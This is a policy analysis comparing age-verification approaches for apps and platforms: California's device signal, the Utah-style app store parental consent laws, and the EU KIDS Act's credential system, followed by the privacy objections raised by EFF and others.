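Children's advocates saw the act as a first step. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said it "begins to lay the groundwork" for age-appropriate services, and the group that sponsored the act later supported extending it to websites. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the smaller amount of data and the greater certainty for businesses in its commentary *Examining California’s Digital Age Assurance Act*, but saw "room for improvement".

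Supporters also hoped that other states would copy California. Ted Lempert, president of Children Now, which sponsored the bill, said it should be "a national model" (Children Now, 2025). PYMNTS's *Silicon Valley, Hollywood Tussle Over California Online Age-Check Bill* (2025) reported that technology companies shared that hope because one national system would be easier to follow than several. However, Dinzeo (2026) reported in *California eyes age-signal gambit; will other states follow suit?* that few states had adopted the device approach by January 2026 and most legislatures were still pursuing parental consent through app stores. A developer with customers in both California and Utah will have to work with both systems.

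## The case for proof of age and parental consent: app store laws in other states

Four states have chosen a stricter system than California's. Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025, Texas and Louisiana followed within months, and Alabama followed in February 2026. All four laws require app stores to verify their customers' ages and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Supporters think a declared age is too easy to fake, and that knowing a child's age does little good if the child can still install any app.

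### Why supporters want more than a declared age

A 15-year-old in California who sets up her own phone can pass as an adult by entering a false birth year. An app store law makes this much harder by requiring the store to verify that she is an adult.

Supporters also argue from contract law. A child who downloads an app accepts its terms of service, which often let the company collect her data. Supporters think apps should be treated like a gym, which would want a parent's signature before enrolling a 15-year-old. In Louisiana Radio Network's *Governor Landry signs App Store Accountability Act* (2025), Gene Mills of the Louisiana Family Forum objected to "big tech titans making deals with kids" who have no legal authority to consent. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton argued that his state's law lets parents "review the commercial transactions" that stores and developers propose to their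 children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026). Utah's lawmakers also chose this approach because they expected a law about contracts to survive lawsuits better than their earlier attempts to regulate content, Broadband Breakfast reported.

A consent rule also covers apps that no legislature has thought about. A 15-year-old in California can install a new anonymous messaging app without her mother knowing. In Utah, her mother would first get a request describing the data the app collects and shares, and she could refuse.

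The link between a child's account and a parent's would also be useful in California, because SB 1119 leaves open how a chatbot operator should confirm who the parent is. An app store that had already verified the adult could help.

These arguments are much stronger for a messaging app than for a dictionary, yet the laws require consent for both. A teenager may install dozens of apps, and a parent who gets a request for each one may start approving them without reading them. Supporters can reply that a careless approval leaves the child no worse off than in California, where nobody asks the parent, but the family has done more work and given the store more information for the same result.

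### How Utah's law works

Utah rewrote its law in March 2026 and delayed the main duties until 6 May 2027. From then on, under Utah Code's *App store provider requirements* (2026), the process has five steps:

1. When someone in Utah opens an account with an app store, the store asks for the person's age category and verifies it. The categories match California's four brackets.
2. If the user is a minor, the store requires a link to a parent's account, and it must have verified that the parent is an adult.
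3. Before the minor downloads or buys an app, or pays for something inside one, the store describes the app to the parent and asks for a yes or no.
4. The app's developer requests the user's age category and the parent's decision from the store.
5. If the app later changes its age rating or the kinds of data it collects, or introduces advertisements or purchases for the first time, the store must ask the parent again.

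Stores have another 12 months to verify people who already have accounts. Apps already on a child's phone can stay there unless a parent withdraws consent or the app changes significantly.

A child in Utah may never have to show a document. To verify a minor's age, the store must get a parent's statement of the child's age and combine it with other age information from the account. Daniel Hales of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, calls this "vouching" in *App Store Accountability Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Utah's law therefore relies on a parent's word about a child almost as much as California's does. Its extra protection comes from checking every adult who wants an app store account, including people without children. The 15-year-old cannot get an adult account just by saying she is 19, and she cannot open a second account and pose as her own parent.

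The law requires the check on adults to use "commercially available methods that are reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", but does not specify how accurate the check must be. The 2026 amendments repealed the state's power to write more detailed rules. A store might accept a driving licence or a face scan, and might argue that a credit card is enough.

Utah also has a loose standard for who counts as a parent. The original law required someone with legal authority over the child, but the amended version accepts anyone "reasonably believed" to have it, so a 19-year-old brother might be able to consent. Texas requires the store to verify the adult's legal authority, which would stop the brother but could make it hard for a grandmother raising a child without a court order to consent. Hales expects the Texas rule to make it harder for minors to use apps at all.

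One of Utah's amendments is hard to defend as child protection. The 2025 law exempted certain emergency service and crisis hotline apps from parental consent, but legislators deleted that exemption, perhaps because exceptions based on an app's content are easier to challenge in court. A teenager will need a parent's approval to download a crisis hotline app, even though the reason for the download may be trouble at home. Texas still exempts such apps if they meet several conditions.

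### California's law beside the app store laws

The table draws on Hales for Texas and Louisiana, and on the statute itself for Utah.

| | California | Utah | Texas | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks age | Operating system supplier asks, but nobody checks the answer | App store | App store | App store |
| Proof for an adult | None | A commercially available method designed for accuracy | A commercially reasonable method | As in Utah; the state's digital ID system qualifies |
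| Proof for a minor | None | A parent's statement and other account information | A commercially reasonable method | A parent's statement and other account information are enough |
| Parental consent | None for downloads | Downloads, purchases and in-app purchases | As in Utah, with a ban on blanket consent | As in Utah, and before first use of a preloaded app |
| Data shared with developers | Age bracket | Age category and consent status | Age category and consent status, possibly with the data behind the category | Age category and consent status |
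| Penalties or damages | Up to $2,500 per affected child if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Those in the state's deceptive trade practices law | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Who may sue | Attorney General | A harmed minor or the minor's parent, for certain violations | The state and consumers | Attorney General, after giving 45 days to fix the problem |

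The Texas entry on data comes from the law's odd definition of an age category as the *information* a store collects to place a user in an age group. Hales reads this to mean that a store must send developers the personal data behind the category, which could include details from an identity document. A narrower reading, under which the store sends only the category, fits better with the law's separate duty to limit data collection. Texas also requires developers to delete the personal data after verification.

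Unlike California's law, the Utah and Texas laws apply only to mobile devices, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025) points out. Louisiana added "connected devices" to its law in 2026. It also allowed streaming services to let an adult account holder state the ages of each profile's users.

Utah's app store law gives parents only a limited right to sue. Wiley Rein's *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* describes a right to sue if a violation harms their child, but the enforcement clause in Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) covers only a short list of prohibitions. A store may not enforce a contract against a minor without parental consent, knowingly misrepresent an app to a parent, or share age data improperly. The list does not include failing to verify a user's age or allowing a download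 without consent. If a 15-year-old got an app without permission, her family would need to show that the store then enforced its terms against her, perhaps by holding her to a purchase. The Attorney General cannot act for them either, because the 2026 amendments removed the state's power to enforce the law.

The state gave up that power while defending a lawsuit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, had sued to block the 2025 law. CCIA (2026) wrote that legislators passed the amendments in response to its constitutional claims, and it withdrew the case on 21 April 2026. Leaving enforcement to families can make a law harder to challenge in advance, because there may be no official for a court to restrain. An earlier challenge to Utah's age law for websites failed for that reason, according to Ungovr, a site that tracks legislation.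 Leaving enforcement to families also means that no public authority will check whether stores comply.

### One video app and a 15-year-old in two states

Take a 15-year-old who gets a new phone in June 2027 and wants a video app built around a stream of recommended clips.

In California, her mother enters her age during setup, and the app's developer receives a signal that she is between 13 and 15. The developer must switch off the recommended stream and autoplay, and show her the state's warning label. Nobody asks her mother to approve the app, and her mother cannot authorise the recommended stream.

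In Utah, the mother must first show the app store that she is an adult. She states that her daughter is 15, and the store links their accounts. When the girl tries to download the video app, the store asks her mother for consent. If her mother refuses, the girl cannot download it. If her mother agrees, the developer must confirm the girl's age category and the consent with the store, under Utah Code's *Developer requirements* (2026). The app store law then allows the developer to show the girl the full stream, because it does not regulate an app's features.

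The mother in Utah can keep the app off her daughter's phone but cannot use this law to get a less absorbing version. The mother in California gets that version automatically but has no say over the download.

Utah's rules for conflicting information are simpler than California's. A developer with safety settings for young users must start with the lowest age indicated by either the store's data or its own. If the girl's profile gives her age as 12, she starts with the settings for under-13s. In California, the developer would have to decide whether the profile was "clear and convincing" enough to override the signal. Utah's approach protects more children when records disagree, but it has little effect if the developer has no such settings.

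Utah also allows the developer to use the store's data on the girl, including her age, only to enforce its own age restrictions, comply with the law or run safety features. The developer could not use the data to choose advertisements for her unless doing so served one of those purposes. California's device law does not limit use within a company as clearly.

The video company could avoid much of this work by excluding minors. From May 2027, Utah will let developers ask app stores to stop minors from downloading an app, accepting the risk that companies will shut children out. The Hollywood studios sought this option in California but failed to get it.

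Utah's check on adults does not cover every case. If the girl uses her mother's old phone and the mother is still signed in, both states' systems are likely to report an adult. If she opens the video company's website on a laptop, Utah's app store law does not apply, but California's AB 1709 does, so the company must use a fallback check before showing her the recommended stream.

### Checks on the device, in the store and on the platform

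The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) wants more than one check because any single check will miss some children. It believes devices, app stores and platforms should share responsibility, according to *AVPA calls for layered age assurance ecosystem in response to Pornhub* (McConvey, 2026).

This matters to regulators as well as to the companies that sell age checks. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, uses device-level checks in the United Kingdom, where the law requires age assurance to be "highly effective". Ofcom, the British regulator, was investigating in September whether those checks meet the standard, according to *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* (Burt, 2026).

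Part of the case for layering age checks is that a second check can catch minors who pass the first. Suppose 100 fifteen-year-olds try to pass as adults, and a device check stops 70 of them. If the platform's own check stops 70% of the remaining 30, only 9 get through. These figures are invented, and the result holds only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. If teenagers use an older sibling's identity for both, the second check may stop hardly any of them. Adding a check also increases the number of adults wrongly rejected. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of adults, the two together reject almost 4%.

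California already has a limited form of layering, since social media platforms must use a second method when the device sends no signal. AVPA's argument implies a second check even when the device signals that the user is an adult. That check would catch the girl who lied during setup, but it would also require adults to prove their age to individual platforms, which California's system is designed to avoid.

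AVPA's members would probably sell more age checks under a rule that required them at three points. This makes AVPA a poor judge of how many checks are enough, although the argument about missed children could still be right.

### How the states divided in 2026

Texas's app store law is the first of the four states' laws to be in force, because the Supreme Court declined in July to block enforcement (McGrady, *SCOTUS Allows Enforcement of Texas App Store AV Law*, 2026). Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's. Utah's duties follow in May and Louisiana's on 1 July. Louisiana delayed its start by a year, which Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* links to constitutional challenges in other states.

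Alabama may be the first test of how quickly stores can verify people who already have accounts. JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act* explains that stores have until 1 October 2027 to verify holders of accounts created before 2 October 2026, and to get a parent's consent where the user is a minor. Alabama also kept the power to write verification rules, which Utah gave up. Everett's *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (2026) reports that Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, has asked the public to comment by 8 January on how to judge different methods and how long stores should keep the data. The law starts a week before that deadline, so stores will have to choose their first methods without knowing what the state will recommend.

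More states have adopted Utah's approach than California's. Mondaq's *Utah First State to Amend Its App Store Accountability Act*, written in spring 2026, listed Texas, Louisiana and Alabama as states that had followed Utah. It described California's device law as a modified form of the same idea and named no other state that had enacted a law like California's. Several more states were considering app store bills.

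Many states also regulate websites directly, and a state can use more than one approach. In Texas, for example, the Civil Practice & Remedies Code's *Reasonable Age Verification Methods* requires pornographic websites to check a digital ID or use a commercial system that relies on government identification or transaction records. A 17-year-old there faces one check to open an app store account and another at such a website, and neither company has to accept the other's result.

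Utah has gone further than most states in specifying how accurate a website's age check must be. Its social media law defines an age assurance system as one that identifies minors with at least 95% accuracy, according to Utah Code's *Definitions* (2024). The state's app store law sets no accuracy figure, so a store could meet its duty under that law with a method too inaccurate for the social media law.

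### Federal bills and the fight over liability

Congress could replace these state systems with one rule, but it would have to choose a method and override conflicting state laws. Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative John James of Michigan proposed a federal App Store Accountability Act in 2025, which would take Utah's approach nationwide. Kimery (2026) reports in *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* that the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) had stalled in the Senate by October 2026. Kimery also reports that competing child safety bills do not require age verification, though they could push platforms to find out users' ages. Such a law might create a national duty without settling whether the device, the app store or the platform should check ages.

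Technology companies disagree about that because the choice affects who pays when a check fails. Meta has supported Alabama's law since legislators first considered it in 2025. That year Nicole Lopez, Meta's global director of youth safety policy, told a House committee that "this is what parents want". Everett reported that Meta, X and Snap also sent legislators a joint letter of support. Apple and Google opposed the law, and in October 2026 the CCIA asked a federal court to block it.

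Apple had been opposing such laws since at least 2024, when an earlier attempt in Louisiana failed after what Route Fifty's *Louisiana becomes third state to pass app store accountability law* (2025) called "an aggressive lobbying push" by the company. By October 2026, Apple and Google were also lobbying over the terms of new bills, according to McConvey's *Apple, Google lobby lawmakers to remove liability from draft online safety bills* (2026).

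Meta lobbied Congress for immunity from claims that products such as Instagram harm children, according to Reuters' *Meta lobbies Congress for protection from child-harm lawsuits* (2026), which cited a source and draft legislative language. At the time, Meta faced thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families.

Utah's law shows why Meta would want immunity as well as an app store law. If a store wrongly reports that a 15-year-old is an adult, a developer that relied on the report in good faith and met its other duties is not liable under the law. Utah gives the store no such protection, although Texas and Louisiana give stores some. The developer's protection covers only claims under the app store law, so it would not stop a family from suing Meta over the design of Instagram. The immunity Meta sought from Congress could block such a suit.

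It is reasonable to argue that app stores should verify age, because they already run family accounts, often hold payment details, and can serve thousands of apps with one check. But a store cannot turn off autoplay inside Instagram or change what Instagram recommends to a 15-year-old. The platform controls those features, so a store's duty to verify age is a weak reason to relieve platforms of liability for the harm their designs cause.

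## The case for a common public system: the European Union

About a week after Newsom signed California's package, the trade publication Biometric Update covered two governments' different approaches to checking ages. McConvey (2026) wrote in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* that California aimed to make device-based checks the standard. A day earlier, Burt (2026) had reported in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted age checks across social media, app stores, games and AI services. In the long term, people would use a public identity app for those checks.

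In California, the phone passes on an age that somebody typed in, while in the European design it holds proof of age from a body that has checked a document. The European Commission also wants one system for 27 countries, whereas American states have split between device checks and app store laws.

### What the EU KIDS Act would require

The European Commission published its draft EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Under the draft, children under 15 could not open their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms, and one age limit would replace differing national rules (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). The draft is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state.

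*Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer's overview from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, lists seven categories of service that the draft covers, including social networks, video platforms, app stores, games, AI companions and general chatbots. A few rules also apply to operating systems. The draft exempts non-profit encyclopaedias, educational archives, open-source platforms and government services. It also doesn't cover messaging services, which Dreyer finds notable because strangers often reach children there.

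The age limits for accounts apply to social networks and video platforms with at least one risky feature, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers or recommendations based on a user's profile. According to Dreyer, every large platform has at least one of these features. Small companies are not exempt.

| User's age | Access to a social network or video platform with risky features |
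|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account; a parent's account can open a restricted version of a video service made for young children, for up to an hour a day |
| 13 or 14 | A restricted account that a parent sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account without a parent's permission, with protections for minors |
| 18 or over | Their own account; the protections end once a check establishes that they are an adult |

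Parents can shorten the daily hour but not extend it. The draft sets no age limit for watching videos without an account.

A second set of rules concerns how services work. Social networks and video platforms may not encourage compulsive use by minors, for example through autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks or rewards for posting. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the protections apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18. California's chatbot law gives operators a similar choice between checking age and protecting everyone, but the European draft would extend that choice to social media and games.

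App stores come under the same default rule. The design duties cover areas such as age-appropriate access and purchases, so a store must treat a customer as a minor unless it has established that she is an adult.

Reports differ on how the draft treats AI chatbots. In *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, Stanciuc (2026) summarised it as switching them off for minors. Galissaire describes design duties for AI companions and general chatbots, duties that would make little sense if minors could not use these services at all. The draft defines AI companions and general chatbots separately, which avoids California's argument over whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

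### How strict the checks would be

The draft's fifth chapter sets out when a provider must use age verification and when a weaker method, such as age estimation, is enough. The Commission had already made a similar distinction in its July 2025 guidelines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Those guidelines recommend verification for pornography and gambling, according to SCL's *European Commission sets out approach for age verification*.

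But the DSA itself does not require age verification. It lists it only as one measure that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) concluded that it was still unclear whether platforms had to use verification. The KIDS Act would settle that question for the services it covers.

Once the law applies, platforms have six months to find out which existing account holders are under 15. They can skip the check if they already have "high certainty" that a holder is at least 15, for instance because the account is old enough or has a credit card attached. After six months, they must deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. California's law on addictive features would instead let a platform keep such an account open and switch those features off.

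According to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, regulators could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Companies would also have to file compliance plans and submit new products to an independent auditor. The authorities that enforce the DSA would supervise platforms, games platforms and app stores, while those that enforce the EU's AI Act would supervise chatbots.

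None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree, and either can change the age limits or the methods. The Commission collected public comments until 26 November and will give both institutions a summary, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*.

### How a phone would prove an age

The Commission has developed a free age verification app whose source code anyone can inspect. Countries can adapt its design or build it into the European Digital Identity Wallet, a broader app for carrying official identity documents on a phone. An age check has five steps:

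1. The user asks an issuer for proof of age. The Commission plans to publish a list of issuers that it trusts.
2. The issuer confirms the user's age from a passport, an identity card or a national electronic ID.
3. The issuer sends the phone a credential, which is a small file confirming that the holder has reached a certain age. The issuer signs the file digitally, so any alteration would make the signature invalid.
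4. When a website or app needs to know whether the user is over 18, it sends a request to the phone and the user approves it.
5. The website checks that the proof comes from a listed issuer. It learns that the user is over 18, but not her name or birth date.

The issuer is not involved in the last two steps, so it does not need to know which websites she visits. A user could prove an age of 15 or 16 by phone in the same way if an issuer had confirmed it.

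Leaving out the name does not make the proof fully anonymous. A digital signature is a long number, and if the phone sent the same one to a dating site and a newspaper, the two companies could compare records and see that they had the same visitor. The issuer could prevent this by sending the phone a batch of single-use credentials, but an issuer that kept copies could still work with a website to identify the visitor.

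A zero-knowledge proof closes that gap by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

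In an age check, the phone plays Anna's part and the website plays Ben's. The phone proves that it holds a valid credential from a listed issuer, without showing the credential or its signature. Software can compress the exchange into a single message. The website cannot match the proof to another website's records or to the issuer's.

Even a perfect proof of age protects a user's privacy only during the age check. If she then logs in to a social network under her own name, the company knows who she is. The privacy gain is greatest on sites that people visit without an account, such as pornography sites.

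### What countries have built so far

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promoted the app in April 2026. On 29 April the Commission adopted a non-binding recommendation that member states give all EU citizens access to private age verification by 31 December, the day before California's device law takes effect. The Commission also recommends that they use its design.

In September, LaCasse still expected the app to be released only by the end of the year. Some countries are using their own software. *Croatia eyes mGrađani for age verification as EU KIDS Act advances* (Liang, 2026) reports that Croatia is preparing its national identity app for age checks. Because each country can customise the design, the "app" in the Commission's announcements could become many different apps, with stronger privacy in some countries than in others.

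### Why a public system appeals to the Commission

Von der Leyen compares the app to a shop that asks for proof of age before selling alcohol, according to Euronews (2026). The app reveals less than an identity card, which also shows the shop assistant the customer's name and birth date. The Commission does not want to rely on a declared age for the same reason that few people would let a shop sell alcohol to anyone who says she is 18.

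The Commission also had in mind its preliminary finding in April 2026 that Meta had not done enough about the risk of children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook, despite Meta's own minimum age of 13.

A public system also gives phone companies less control. In California, Apple, Google and Microsoft will collect users' ages and run the system that sends them to apps. In Europe, a public list would determine whose proof of age counts, and outsiders could inspect the code. The age-verification app would still run on Apple's and Google's phones and have to follow their technical rules, but neither company would need to keep a record of the user's age.

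The European proof can also reach websites, unlike California's signal. A credential works wherever a site can send a request to the user's phone.

In May, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she preferred one rule to 27 national laws (The Next Web, 2026). The argument for a common system is partly economic, because a video company could connect to one system and serve the whole EU. It has no equivalent option in the United States. A child would also keep the same protections when her family moved from Lisbon to Berlin.

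These advantages depend on how many companies and users choose the public app. LaCasse describes it as only one acceptable method under the KIDS Act. If a platform preferred face scans, its users would get little benefit from a well-designed credential. *The EU KIDS Act Could Put Young Gamers' Privacy at Risk* (Levinzon, 2026) warns that some methods may still involve identity documents or facial images, especially when outside companies run the checks. Levinzon co-founded a company that sells VPNs, which people use to get around such checks, but the warning is sound. Parliament could address this risk by requiring every platform to offer the public app alongside any other method.

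### Disagreement over the age limit

Governments and experts disagreed about the age limit until days before the Commission published its draft. *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission's expert panel favoured 13 and France wanted 15. The panel had met three times between March and June and produced a 150-page report with 14 recommendations, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission calls for mandated age assurance for social media*. The draft allows supervised accounts at 13 and independent ones at 15.

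France had already tried to act alone. Its parliament passed a ban on social media for children under 15, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in August. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the council found that the ban disproportionately limited freedom of expression and that legislators had not provided the privacy safeguards age verification would require. A well-specified public app might answer the privacy objection, but it would not address the one about freedom of expression.

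PYMNTS adds that countries differ on who legally counts as a minor, which could complicate a common system. The KIDS Act would set the age at 18 throughout the EU, though some national differences would remain. For example, a 15-year-old in Germany could open an account under the Act, but her parents would still have to consent to the company's use of her personal data.

A phone can prove one age as easily as another, so these disputes are not a serious problem for the technology, but they could delay the law. California's system starts in January, while the EU has only a draft that two institutions have yet to agree on. Until they do, national governments will be tempted to write their own rules, and companies will have less reason to connect to the common app.

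### People without documents, and scans that leak

People without a valid passport, identity card or electronic ID cannot use one to get a credential, which could exclude some recent migrants and teenagers who have never needed a document. Others have no phone of their own. The Commission promises that its app will work on any device, according to JD Supra's *European Commission announces digital age verification app*, but this does not help people who lack a document.

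The rule on existing accounts makes the problem worse. A 19-year-old who opened her account last year and has no credit card could lose it if she cannot prove her age by the deadline. Platforms could offer her a face scan instead, but that would mean collecting more sensitive data. An issuer could also accept confirmation from a school or bank, though the Commission would have to decide how far to trust it.

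A breach in September exposed identity scans held by a private verification company. According to Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, hackers had access to the scans for more than a year. The database contained 153 million scans of driving licences and gained another 400,000 on the day the breach became public. Masnick concluded that no form of age verification is safe.

That goes further than the evidence. The company exposed people by keeping their scans, whereas an issuer in the European system could check a passport, sign the credential and delete the image. Whether issuers delete the images depends on the rules and on inspections. The European Commission (2026) wants independent experts to test the security of national apps, and it will list only providers that meet its privacy and security standards. A breach at a listed issuer that had kept its scans would be as bad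 as the one Masnick describes.

Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, raised a different danger. He told Reuters that the law would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals", partly because companies would hold data linking children to their parents. His group's members have a financial interest, since they would have to pay for the checks, but a zero-knowledge proof of age does not solve this problem. To open a supervised account for a 13-year-old, a platform has to know which adult is responsible for the child, and an anonymous proof that somebody is over 18 cannot establish that.

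Civil liberties groups object to the age limits as well as the technology. Schmon (2026) wrote for EFF that the draft would undermine the privacy of all users, in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*. The Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe urged legislators to enforce the DSA before writing new rules, according to MLex's *EU experts' child-access report criticized over age-verification risks* (2026). This advice has some merit because the DSA already lets the Commission act against addictive design without requiring age checks, and the Commission has reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over such design.

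### A 15-year-old in Paris and Los Angeles

Suppose that at the end of 2026, a 15-year-old in Paris installs a video app built around a stream of recommended clips. No national age limit stops her from opening an account. The DSA requires the platform to protect minors but leaves it considerable freedom in how to establish her age.

The table compares what would happen under the KIDS Act, if it passed unchanged, with what California will require from January 2027.

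| | Paris, under the draft KIDS Act | Los Angeles, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| How the app establishes her age | A credential from a listed issuer, or another accepted method | The age that she or a parent entered on the phone |
| What the app learns | With a credential, that she is at least 15 | That she is 13 to 15 |
| Parent's permission to open an account | Not required | Not required |
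| Recommended stream and autoplay | Restricted until a check shows that she is 18 | Forbidden until she is 16; then autoplay is allowed, and the stream with a parent's consent |
| If the app cannot establish her age | No account, and protections for minors by default | A fallback check before any addictive feature |
| On the app's website | She can use the same credential | No signal from the device, though the company knows her age range if she logs in |

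The two girls would see similar versions of the app at 15, but not at 14 or 16. At 14, the girl in Paris would need a parent to set up her account and could use it for an hour a day. The girl in Los Angeles could have her own account without the recommended stream, and the state's social media law would set no daily limit. At 16, the girl in Los Angeles could have autoplay again, while the girl in Paris would have to wait until she was 18.

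The European system is more work for adults. A 40-year-old in Paris must show that she is an adult to get the full version of the app, while one in Los Angeles only has to type her age into her phone once. But the European default is safer when information is missing. A platform with no information about a user must protect her, whereas an adult age on a Californian phone normally switches the protections off, even if a child entered it.

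The Parisian could still cheat with help from her 18-year-old brother. He could approve an age request on his phone, and the website would receive a valid proof. Strong privacy makes this harder to detect, because a site that receives zero-knowledge proofs could not tell if he had done the same for 30 classmates from one phone. The app could limit how many proofs a phone issues each day or require the owner's fingerprint each time, but he could still help his sister once under either rule.

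### Britain's device-level controls

Britain is considering a third design, in which controls on the device itself provide some of the protection. McConvey (2026) reported in *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires* that the government plans to legislate for these controls after a deadline expired. The government has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s.

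Unlike a signal, a control can work without an app's cooperation. A phone with its own controls could block an app or an image directly, including one from a foreign company that ignores the law. These controls would also give the phone's maker more power over what a child sees. The phone would still need a way to identify the user as a child, so Britain would have to choose between an age that a parent enters and one that somebody has checked.

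## The case against age gates: privacy and access

California, Utah and the European Commission disagree about how to establish a user's age, but they all assume that somebody should. EFF rejects that assumption. It argues that a system for identifying children has to check everyone's age, that such systems tend to expand, and that they cut young people off from information and friendships they need.

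### Asking everyone in order to find the children

An app cannot identify minors without also asking adults their age. In *A.B. 1709* (2026), its letter asking Newsom to veto the social media law, EFF warned that age gates "force everyone to give up more personal information". In April, when the bill was still an account ban, EFF argued in *Act Now to Stop California’s Paternalistic and Privacy-Destroying Social Media Ban* (2026) that many people would stay off social media rather than give up their anonymity, which matters most to those who risk retaliation for what they write.

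California's age question is a small intrusion for an adult setting up a new phone. She enters a birth date that nobody checks, and her apps receive a signal that she is 18 or over, which is true of roughly four in five Californians. She can still post under a false name. The anonymity argument is much stronger against the fallback check, because an adult who opens a social network in a browser may have to scan her face to get a personalised feed.

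The signal reveals more about children. Only about one Californian in 25 is aged 13 to 15, so a developer who receives that bracket learns something fairly specific. PPC Land reported that Kate Charlet, a Google privacy executive, argued in June 2025 that centralised checks multiply the risk by spreading children's data to every developer that requests it. She was criticising the app store model, but California requires every developer with an app in a store to make the request. A dishonest game maker would learn which of its players are under 13 without asking them.

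Supporters can reply that such a developer could already ask players for their ages, as many apps do, and that the act forbids it from selling the answers. But the ban on sharing helps only if the Attorney General can detect violations.

### What each company learns

| Company | What it learns through the act | What it can connect this to |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system supplier | The primary user's age or birth date | The user's account, device and family group |
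| App store | The age bracket | The customer's downloads and payments |
| App developer | The age bracket, and any change it sees when it asks again | Whatever the app collects, such as a name, location or viewing history |
| Advertising company with code inside an app | Nothing | |
| Website with no app | Nothing | |

Apple may learn little new, since an Apple Account already includes a birth date. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy* says the company also records which apps received an age range and when, but encrypts the record so that Apple cannot read it. The same notice warns that a developer may link the age range to personal data it collects separately. An age bracket is anonymous on its own, but storing it with an email address links it to a particular child.

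Apple's and Google's interfaces can also send more than an age bracket. Apple's can indicate whether certain parental controls are on. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists a field that shows whether a parent or guardian manages the user's age. An app could infer from either that a teenager's parents supervise her phone closely. Under California's minimum-information rule, both companies should probably leave these details out.

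### How repeated requests reveal a birthday

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the signal as "non-identifying". That is fair for a single signal, but a series of them can reveal a user's birth date.

Suppose a 15-year-old installs a weather app in January 2027, and the app requests the signal every morning. The signal initially places her in the 13 to 15 bracket, which leaves about 1,096 possible birth dates. It is still "13 to 15" on 3 March, but changes to "16 to 17" on 4 March. If the operating system updates her bracket on her birthday, the app's developer can infer that she was born on 4 March 2011 or the day before. Weekly requests would narrow her birthday to within a week.

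About a third of the users in this bracket will turn 16 each year. Anyone who is under 18 when they install the app will cross at least one boundary if they keep it long enough. Adults have no boundaries left to cross, so the leak affects only people who were minors when the app first asked. Birth dates are useful to identity thieves, and nobody can change theirs after a breach.

The final text of the act on GovBuddy allows a developer to request the signal "periodically" to stay in compliance and sets no maximum frequency. Another clause forbids requests that no law requires, so the developer of a weather app with no age-related features would struggle to justify daily requests. A social network could justify them more easily, because the signal determines which features it may provide. If "launched from" means every launch, as the act's wording allows, the developer of an app that someone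 opens each morning would have to request the signal each morning.

Both phone companies anticipated this problem. Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app* explains that the company's interface withholds a new age range until the anniversary of the day the user first shared an age range. Google updates its signal two to eight weeks after the birthday. The table shows what the weather app would learn under each approach.

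| When the bracket changes | Birth dates that remain possible | Longest wait for the correct bracket |
|---|---|---|
| On the birthday | 1 | None |
| Two to eight weeks later, as on Google's system | About 43 | Eight weeks |
| On the anniversary of first sharing, as on Apple's | About 365 | Almost a year |

Apple lets an impatient user update the range at once, though doing so just after a birthday gives the date away.

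These delays may conflict with California's act, which requires a "real-time" interface that identifies the user's age bracket. A signal that still shows 13 to 15 eleven months after a girl's sixteenth birthday is wrong on any reading, even if "real-time" refers only to how fast the answer arrives, as Apple could argue. She would lose access for nearly a year to features that the law allows her. Google's delay seems a better compromise. Legislators could remove the doubt by allowing operating systems to wait a few weeks before changing a bracket.

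Apple and Google also stop apps from narrowing down a user's age by asking several different questions. A developer that could ask whether a user was at least 14, and the next day whether she was at least 15, would soon know her exact age. Both companies therefore require custom age ranges to span at least two years, and Google lets a developer change them only once a year. California's fixed brackets should prevent this narrowing altogether.

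### What the breaches show about documents

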